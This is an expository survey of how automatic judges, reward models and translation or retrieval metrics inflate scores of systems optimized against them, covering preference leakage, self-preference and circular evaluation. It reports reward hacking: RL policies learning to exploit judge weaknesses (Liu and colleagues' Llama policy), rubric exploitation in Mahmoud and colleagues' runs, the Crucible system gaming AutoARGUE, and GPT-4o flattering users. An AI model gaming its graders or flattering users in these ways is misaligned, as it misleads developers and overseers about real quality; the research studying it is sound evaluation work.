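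Meta then compared the finished models with ChatGPT. Its own reward models scored Llama 2 higher on both helpfulness and safety from the third round of reinforcement learning onward. Meta acknowledged that these reward models might favor Llama 2 and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2's lead shrank, though its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. In a separate test on about 4,000 requests, human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT about 32.5% of the time, and called the other 31.5% ties. Llama 2 therefore did best when scored by the reward models used to train it and worst when rated by people, although the human test used different requests and allowed ties, so its result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

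## Language models as both teacher and examiner

Meta trained its reward models for Llama 2 on people's choices between responses. Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the teacher instead. If the same model then grades the student, the student may score higher partly because it resembles its teacher.

A model judge's preferences can shape a policy in three ways. The judge can write example answers for the policy to imitate. It can pick the better of two existing responses, and the developer can train the policy on those choices with DPO or a reward model. Or it can score the policy's own responses during reinforcement learning, as gpt-4o-mini did in work by Gunjal and colleagues.

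These routes probably transfer the judge's taste to different degrees. An example answer shows the judge's tone, layout and habits in every sentence, while a choice between two responses from other models shows only which one the judge rated higher. A direct score also reveals little about any one response. But the policy can try a huge number of responses and learn to repeat whatever scores well, including kinds of response the judge would never write.

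### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

The final grade often comes from AlpacaEval 2.0 or Arena-Hard, two public benchmarks in which a model judge normally compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark then reports a win rate. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for response length and has 805 questions, which are easier than Arena-Hard's 500.

GPT-4 was long the usual judge on both benchmarks and also a popular source of training examples. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage* that the leaderboards include models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on answers from GPT models. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, has separate sections for hard prompts and creative writing, and uses GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as the judge.

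### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues use "preference leakage" for the extra score a student model gets because its judge is related to the model that wrote its training data. In their formal definition, the student's expected score from the related judge is higher than it would be from an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. They distinguish three ways in which the data writer and the judge can be related:

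- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer made it by training the other model further or by training on the other's outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and so probably share much of their design and training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 requests. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions without any assistant training because the finished assistants might already have learned from another model's answers. They then compared the copies in pairs on both benchmarks, with the teachers as judges.

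The leakage score for two teachers, A and B, starts from the win rate of A's student against B's student. Judge A gives one win rate and judge B another. The first step is to find how far A's own figure exceeds the average of the two:

excess for A = (win rate from A − average win rate) / average win rate

The leakage score is the mean of this excess and the corresponding excess for B's student.

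On AlpacaEval 2.0, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. Its average win rate was 45.95%, so it scored 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above that average when its own teacher judged. Gemini's student won 63.2% of comparisons with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its own teacher's judging put it 16.9% above its average of 54.05%. The mean of the two increases is 18.4%.

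When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score almost equals the gap between the two judges' verdicts, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3 points. So it measures how much more each judge favors its own student than the other judge does. The score doesn't show which judge is biased, and it would be zero if both had the same bias.

| Student | Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
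|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The pairs that include Gemini have large scores, which are statistically significant on Arena-Hard (p < 0.01). The GPT-4o and Llama pair shows no leakage. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose average scores were between 10% and 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, but between −3.5% and 0.9% with Llama.

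Human judgments help explain this pattern. Three annotators compared the students' responses to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' majority votes, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This fits the near-zero scores for the pairs that include Llama but not Gemini, though 100 questions give only a rough ordering.

The exact size of a leakage score depends on details of the test. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard but lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

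### How leakage depends on the relationship and the training

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relationship between data writer and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same requests | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, new requests | 22.3% |
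| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new student, and the original teachers judged the results. Their preference for the new student was almost as strong as for their direct students. A developer could therefore train a model that GPT-4o favors without ever using GPT-4o's answers, if the training data came from a model that had learned from GPT-4o. Few developers could rule this out, because companies rarely disclose what their models learned from.

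The family tests used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the students in one case and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro in the other. The drop to 2.8% may exaggerate the benefit of using a more distantly related judge, because the older models are also weaker judges, and a judge whose choices are partly random shows less of any preference it has.

The training method also made a large difference. Training the model to imitate the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% in the table. For DPO, the researchers trained Mistral first on human-written examples, then on each teacher's choices between pairs of existing responses, which gave 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the model's prompt as examples, without any training, gave −2.7%.

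So written examples passed on much more of the judge's taste than choices did, at least with this amount of training. The experiment did not test training with direct rewards, where a policy can keep searching for higher scores.

Li and colleagues replaced between 30% and 90% of the teacher's answers with answers written by humans or other models. Leakage fell roughly in proportion to the teacher's share of the data, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students within a model family generally showed more leakage. The researchers suggest that small models mostly pick up surface features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. Leakage was weakest on mathematical questions and stronger on writing and programming.

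Evidence from real leaderboards is much more limited. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model was the judge, than on LMArena, where people vote. Leakage would produce such a gap, but a difference this small across three models could easily have another cause.

### Whether judges recognize their students

A judge might favor its students because it can tell which responses are theirs. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether a response came from a model trained on its data. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The judges were also unreliable when asked to pick their student's response from a pair, with accuracies of 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8%.

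The responses contained identifiable traces of the teacher. BERT, a much smaller model, learned to identify which of three student models had written a response. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The judges' verdicts could therefore depend on these traces even though the judges could not use them to name the author when asked.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the responses. For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing distinctive style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, the reductions were smaller, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Much of the preference remained after each rewrite, so either several features contribute or the rewriting was incomplete.

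Telling a judge to be impartial does not seem to work. Li and colleagues collected comparisons with human verdicts in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, and measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored the student than its rival. The difference was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 after a warning against self-preference. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it only to 15.6. The best method reduced it to 7.3, but required similar held-out examples to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it.

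### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own responses, whether or not anyone trains on them. A student model trained to imitate the judge's answers may also benefit from this tendency.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model. Each model summarized 2,000 news articles, then compared its own summaries with those by people and by the other models. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

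Suppose GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each compare a summary by GPT-4 with one by GPT-3.5. If both judged impartially by the same standard, GPT-4's confidence in its own summary and GPT-3.5's confidence in its own would add up to 1. The sum was above 1 for each pair of models. As with the leakage score, this is evidence that at least one judge in each pair favored its own work, but it doesn't show which one.

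Panickssery and colleagues also asked the models which summaries were their own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and the two weaker models did better than chance overall. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. Across the trained versions, self-preference increased linearly with the models' ability to recognize their own summaries.

The researchers suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them, and checked some other explanations. Judges did not generally prefer summaries by the newly trained models to those by the original models, so better writing does not explain the rise in self-preference. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. The researchers also labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels.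 On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labeled as their own. Swapping had no clear effect on the other set, or on either set for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis. Recognition also seems unnecessary for this kind of bias, since judges in the later leakage experiments favored students they could not reliably identify.

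### When the judge's own answer is better

A judge may also choose its own answer because the answer is better. Summaries are a poor test of this because they have no answer key. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The important cases were those where exactly one answer was correct.

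Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest judges, chose its own answer to one of these mathematics problems, it was the correct one 96.6% of the time. Models that solved more tasks were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three kinds of task. Chen and colleagues conclude that most self-preference in strong models is legitimate.

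But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger judges were generally more likely to do this, though the trend was weak for programming. They make fewer mistakes, but those may be on harder problems, where the correct answer is also harder to recognize.

These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose exactly one of the two answers is right on each of 100 questions, and the judge wrote the right one on 90 of them. If the judge always chose its own answer, without assessing either answer, it would be right 90% of the time, and 90% of its self-preference would count as legitimate. The high percentages therefore overstate how well these judges can tell good answers from bad ones, and the results on questions they answered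 wrongly are more informative.

Those mistakes are the main worry when the judge is also the teacher. If a student copies an error from its teacher's answers, the teacher may well approve the error in the test. Chen and colleagues tested only the judges' own answers, so it is not known whether the effect is as strong for a student's answers.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict chose their own wrong answers less often on the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and models trained to reason at length chose them least often.

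### Separating bias from quality

For open-ended tasks, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings to estimate how much of a judge's preference is deserved. Their method fits a formula to a large set of scores. In simplified form, it is

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + s + f + error

The term *a* accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is overall, and *b* measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The formula includes *s* only if the judge wrote the response, and *f* only if another model in its family did. So *s* is the bonus that a judge gives its own response over one that people rated equally highly.

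In the researchers' illustration, a = 0, b = 0.8 and s = 0.25. If people rate two responses at 0.5, the judge scores its own at 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the other at 0.40. If people rate the judge's response at 0.4 and the other at 0.7, the judge scores them at 0.57 and 0.56, so it looks impartial. If people instead rate the judge's response at 0.7 and the other at 0.4, the judge's scores are 0.81 and 0.32, and only about half of the 0.49 gap is bias. Someone who saw only the judge's scores could not distinguish these cases.

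Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models, each of which answered 596 requests and judged all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer for helpfulness and five other qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers, while two older Claude models did so almost not at all. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favored answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

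The bonuses were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias. The main results held when the researchers controlled for length, and also when the reference scores came from model judges instead of people. To keep the second check from being circular, the researchers removed all answers from the reference judges' own model family.

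The method depends on the quality of its human ratings. Annotators gave identical ratings 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so many would have matched by chance. After correction for chance, agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was 0.47 for helpfulness. If the ratings are too noisy to show a real difference in quality, the formula can count that difference as self-preference. The formula also counts anything that both people and the judge like as quality, so it can't detect a shared preference for length or confident language.

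Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated bonuses from a judge's scores when the new responses resemble the ones used for the estimate. A policy trained on the judge's preferences may produce responses that differ from those, so developers would need new human ratings of its responses.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the third route, in which a judge supplies the reward directly. Their design follows the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, takes the place of human labelers. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b to score about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. The judges' scores served as rewards for training the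 policies with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies on 1,000 new requests, so its scores were the reference for both training the judges and testing the policies.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the judges that scored immediately showed ordinary overoptimization. Most reached the maximum training score of 9, but their reference scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty and rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it either.

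With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising along with the training score. It rose slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. By the standard of the earlier experiments, training was still improving the policies.

The gains also carried over to another judge. Liu and colleagues tested a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, on Arena-Hard-V2 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. This benchmark uses different requests and compares responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. The researchers trained a second version using a reasoning judge that compared pairs.

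| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

These figures overstate how well the 8-billion-parameter model wrote. They place it just below o3, a leading model at the time of its release, and above the judge itself. But when the researchers read the policy's responses, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judges instead of serving the requests. All of the more than 100 responses they inspected did this. They changed the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times to counter it, without success. Policies based on two other small models did not do as well on Arena-Hard-V2, so these exploits do not always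 transfer to a new judge.

The relationships between the judges may explain part of the result. The smaller judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this step, the reference scores fell as they had with the immediate judges. This training may have passed on gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its standards, so that a policy trained against the small judge learned to exploit the large one too. GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, may share some of these weaknesses.

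Checking the judges beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The 14-billion-parameter immediate judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly higher than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's 85.9. Both judges were scoring responses that other models had written before the training began. Reasoning also made judges fairer to rival answers in tests by Chen and colleagues, but those tests did not involve a policy being trained to raise its score.

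## Measured cases from machine translation and document retrieval

Liu and colleagues found exploits by reading their policy's responses, but reading does not show how much the exploits inflated the scores. Researchers in machine translation and document retrieval can measure the inflation because they collect human judgments alongside automatic scores. Those judgments are about translation quality and document relevance, not helpfulness. Raters can also check a translation against its source, while advice often has no such reference. The effect sizes therefore don't apply to assistants, but the mechanism does. A developer optimizes output for an automatic rater, the same rater or a related one gives it a higher score, and people then judge how much of the gain is real.

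### Choosing the translation with the best score

In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a developer samples perhaps 100 translations of a sentence from a model and uses a metric to score each one against the others, as if the others were correct. The translation with the highest average score becomes the output. Some metrics need only the source sentence and the translation. With these, the developer keeps the highest-scoring translation, as in best-of-n sampling with a reward model. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next word.

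Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Newer ones are neural networks. COMET, for example, was trained to predict human ratings of translations, so it closely resembles a reward model.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with one metric at a time. On every metric that compares translations with a reference, the translations selected with that metric got the best score. Scores usually improved on related metrics too, but often worsened on unrelated ones.

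| Metric reporting the score | Greedy decoding | Chosen by MetricX (neural) | Chosen by chrF (character overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 1.54 |
| XCOMET-XXL (neural) | 82.3 | 85.5 | 82.6 |
| COMET22 (neural) | 85.2 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 58.6 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 25.8 |

Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They generally found the translations chosen by a single metric no better than greedy translations, and significantly worse in four combinations of metric and language pair. Raters judged the choices of one metric, MetricX-QE, worse than greedy translations, although six other neural metrics scored those choices higher. A developer who checked the result with any of those six would have measured an improvement that the raters did not find.

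In one example, a Chinese seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. Selecting by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a fluent translation in which the item is out of stock. Selecting by one metric often made translations more fluent but less accurate. On Chinese user reviews translated into English, selecting by MetricX lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36.

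Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen in this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation models were less fluent and so had more room to improve. They did not test this explanation, and only one person rated each translation. Choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics did beat greedy decoding in the human ratings, much as ensembles of reward models improved policies.

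Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, compared two ways of improving English-to-Chinese translations, using a larger model and selecting translations with COMET. With the larger model, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a sentence had improved or worsened more than 70% of the time. With COMET selection, they disagreed on about a third of sentences, mostly because COMET's score rose while chrF's fell. The researchers found the same distortion when they compared COMET's scores with human ones. The problem also occurred with model judges. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

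The distortion was weaker when a metric only selected training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples that a metric picked from 10 million. Each metric still gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selections, but most metrics of both kinds scored these models above one trained on random examples. Preference training also affects outputs indirectly, through training, but the researchers did not test it. Reinforcement learning against a reward model may be closer to direct selection, since it keeps adjusting the policy to raise its score.

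The researchers also propose a correction. They use translations from unaffected systems to learn how the compromised metric's scores normally relate to those of other metrics, then replace the inflated score with the one this relationship predicts. On most language pairs, the corrected scores matched human rankings better than leading metrics did.

### Wrong numbers and names

Selecting for a high score can expose a weakness that hardly matters in ordinary use. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used the metric COMET to select from 100 translations of each sentence, in both directions between German and English. In one German sentence, a musician leaves a band in 1970, but the selected translation gave the year as 1980.

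The researchers checked every number in the source sentences and the chosen translations. About 4.4% were errors when translations were chosen using BLEU, compared with 7.2% using COMET's 2020 version and 16.6% using its 2021 version. Some translations chosen using COMET also contained misspelled names.

To find out why, they made small changes to correct translations and measured how far COMET's score fell. In translations into English, replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.270 points. Replacing one digit in a number lowered it by only 0.024, even though a wrong digit changes the facts and readers can usually still understand a misspelled noun.

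Standard decoding rarely produced wrong numbers, so COMET's small penalty for them had little effect on the results. A pool of 100 random translations contained many more such errors, and COMET did not penalize them enough to keep them out of the selected translations. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 artificial examples of wrong numbers and names. This reduced the errors but did not eliminate the weakness.

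### Reordering search results with the judge's own labels

In TREC, an annual series of evaluations, teams run their search systems on the same queries and human assessors judge the relevance of the results. An automatic judge called UMBRELA also assessed the results of a 2024 task by prompting GPT-4o to grade each passage. The 75 systems ranked in much the same order under the human and automatic judgments, and some researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace the assessors. Clarke and Dietz (2024) disputed this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*.

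The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau:

tau = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share of pairs in opposite orders)

The two rankings of the 75 systems had a tau of 0.89, which means they disagreed on about one pair in eighteen. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they disagree on half of all pairs.

Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team built UMBRELA into its system. They reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, which consistently improved the systems' scores under human judgments. They then used the same grades to evaluate the reordered results.

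| Systems compared | Tau with human ranking, as submitted | Tau after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The 0.89 figure includes the 15 weakest systems, which are easy to tell apart, so 0.63 is more fairly compared with 0.84. On that comparison, the share of pairs ranked in opposite orders rose from 8% to 18%. Among the best systems, agreement was already poor, and reordering made it only slightly worse. This matters for research because a new method normally has to beat the best existing ones.

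The score inflation is easier to see. NDCG measures how close a ranking is to the ideal order, where 1 is perfect. Twelve reordered systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG by UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

The fall in tau is harder to interpret. Reordering every system's results by the same labels makes the systems more alike, so even an unbiased judge would find them harder to rank. People had also judged only 27 of the 301 queries. The simulation used the same UMBRELA labels to reorder the results and to score them, so UMBRELA's chance errors counted as improvements along with its consistent biases. A team that ran its own copy of UMBRELA would probably get somewhat different labels and a smaller boost.

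Clarke's team had also entered two real systems that used language models as judges. One reordered the organizers' baseline results, which moved them from 9th to 4th place by human judgment and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA's. The other, designed to exploit automatic judging, pooled documents from 15 searches and used GPT-4o to grade them and compare the best in pairs. It came 5th by UMBRELA's judgments, two places below the first system, but 28th by human ones, so its apparent improvement was largely illusory.

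Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found a similar bias in judges other than UMBRELA. They had each of eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results, judge all eight. Each judge rated its own re-ranker highest, then others from the same family, much as language models favor their own summaries. In 40% to 50% of comparisons, re-ranker judges matched human assessments at least as well as UMBRELA did. A judge could therefore agree well with people on other systems' results and still favor its own.

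### Knowing the evaluation in advance

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) studied systems that find documents and use them to write reports with citations. For each of 19 report requests, human assessors had read the documents and, without help from a language model, written 10 to 20 questions that a good report should answer. A program called AutoARGUE used Llama 3.3 to check whether reports answered the questions and whether the citations supported the text.

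The researchers built a system called Crucible, which used the same Llama model to guess what questions a report should answer and to find sentences that answered them. They then gave it two kinds of inside knowledge. When Crucible had AutoARGUE's prompts, it could discard sentences that would fail the citation check, which raised its citation score by 18% to 20%. When it had the assessors' questions, its reports answered 44% to 59% more of them. With both, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on all four measures.

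Giving a system the assessors' questions contaminates the evaluation, like leaking an exam, while letting it filter sentences with the evaluator's own check makes the evaluation circular. The two faults are no longer distinct if a language model can predict the questions. Crucible predicted at least one without help, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a plaintiff.

In Dietz and colleagues' entries to TREC 2025, filtering raised the citation score from AutoARGUE from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. The researchers do not believe these near-perfect scores represent real achievements, but no independent raters graded the reports. When the researchers compared two reports on one request themselves, they could not agree on which contained more relevant facts, though one of them found the filtered report's citations more trustworthy. On a separate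 task, human annotators scored the team's methods between 0.59 and 0.80, so AutoARGUE may have missed real differences.

*DoGMaTiQ* examined 59 real entries to another TREC task, ten of which used Crucible with Llama. It ranked the entries using questions written by language models, then compared those rankings with one based on questions written by people. Tau was 0.73 with Claude's questions and 0.32 with Llama's, which inflated the scores of the Crucible entries. The paper attributes the difference to circularity, but Claude may also have written better questions. Against a ranking produced entirely by people, both sets of questions gave a tau of 0.505. Claude's questions had a clear advantage there only on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top places (0.38 against 0.29).

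### Dietz's co-adaptation argument

Dietz (2026) argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that a judge's success tends to make it unreliable. Researchers first compare the judge with human assessors on existing systems and find good agreement. Many developers then build the judge into their systems because they find that it improves them. The leaderboard fills with systems unlike those on which researchers tested the judge, and rankings increasingly depend on how closely systems match the judge. Developers may then adopt worse systems because the judge scores them higher.

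Her analogy is a contest that defines the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, an old keyword-search method. BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude it was the perfect search engine. Soboroff (2025), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, similarly argues that using a language model to write the answer key caps measured performance. A system that judges relevance better than the model is marked wrong wherever the two disagree.

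Dietz gives four conditions for trusting a model judge:

1. The judge is independent of the systems it scores, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals.
2. It answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall verdict.
3. The evaluation relies on human-made material, such as the assessors' questions, that a language model cannot guess.
4. People check the judge again in every round, with new judgments of current systems.

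AutoARGUE used narrow questions that people had written, but Crucible still scored nearly perfectly once it had the questions and prompts. Human-written material therefore protects an evaluation only while it stays secret and hard to guess, and Dietz acknowledges that writing such material is getting harder. Independence is difficult to confirm because companies rarely disclose their training data, which makes the fourth condition very important.

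### Whether a system can contain human judgment

Dietz relies on people because developers can copy any automatic safeguard. If an evaluator uses a panel of judges or varies the prompts, a developer can train against the same panel or prompts. She argues that a developer cannot embed human judgment in a system "in the same way". *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language account of the argument, makes the stronger claim that human judgment "remains external to the optimization loop".

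This is largely true of a search contest. A team can run UMBRELA on every passage, but it can't get the assessors' judgments before submitting. Systems trained on human ratings are different because they contain an approximation of human judgment, such as COMET or a reward model. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new labelers nearly as well as those of the labelers who supplied their training data, so the policy had trained on preferences that its later human judges shared.

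New human ratings work well against errors that arise when a metric approximates human judgment. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET neglects numbers because its underlying language model represents different numbers too similarly, though they did not rule out that raters were lenient about wrong numbers. If they are right, a person comparing the translation with its source could notice that 1970 had become 1980, just as the raters noticed the seller's missing stock.

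But new ratings are unlikely to reveal a problem when the model has correctly learned what people prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and then tested it on users, whose approval did not reveal that the model was flattering them. Dietz is right that developers can't copy people as exactly as they can copy a model judge, but human judgment is still part of the loop when people's ratings are the training signal. Her first condition, independence from the system being scored, must then apply to human judges too.

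## Grading by people, models and rubrics kept out of training

Holding out a rater may not be enough, because a rater who took no part in training may still share the training rater's tastes. A developer can also hold out requests, preference data, a judge's whole model family, the rubric, or the question that the raters answer. Each of these removes a different kind of inflation from the score.

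| What the developer keeps out of training and selection | Inflation this removes | What can still inflate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests | Answers the policy has memorized | Habits that the same rater likes on any request |
| Part of the preference data | Accidents in the data behind one reward model | Errors common to both parts of the data |
| Individual raters | Quirks of particular people or of one model | Tastes common to similar people or related models |
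| The judge's model family | Tastes common to that family | Tastes that most language models share |
| The rubric | Skill at meeting its particular criteria | Anything that both rubrics overlook |
| The question | Gains from whatever the training question overlooked | Flaws in the new question |

Ouyang and colleagues hired separate labelers for InstructGPT and kept their ratings out of training. Bai and colleagues held out half of their preference data to train a second reward model.

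A developer who replaces the human graders, grading models and rubrics all at once gets the strictest test, but can't tell which change caused any drop in the score. To find out what inflated the original score, the developer has to replace them one at a time.

### Changing only the judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first varied only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and used a model judge's rubric score as the reward. Two of the four main runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, and the other two used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run.

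A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the reference score. The panel graded the same responses as the training judge, with the same rubrics and instructions, so any gap between the training score and the reference score comes from the judges. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it disagreed, it mostly gave the policy credit that the panel did not.

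To follow this over time, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

For example, suppose the training judge credits an answer about a child's fever for meeting four criteria that earned nothing at the previous checkpoint. Their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10. All three panel judges reject the criteria with weights 3 and 1. Only two reject the one with weight 2, and a rejection counts only if it is unanimous. The exploitation rate is therefore (3 + 1)/10 = 40%.

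| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things no panel judge could find in the responses. That share also rose for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, from about 39% to about 64%, so the problem is not confined to very small models.

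These rates describe only the latest gains in score. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 before slipping to 0.360, so the policy kept most of the improvement the panel had found. Some of the rise in the exploitation rate may also be due to chance. Doubtful criteria can gain and lose credit at random from one checkpoint to the next, and they make up more of the new credit once a policy stops improving. The fall in the panel's score is therefore better evidence of harm than the rate alone.

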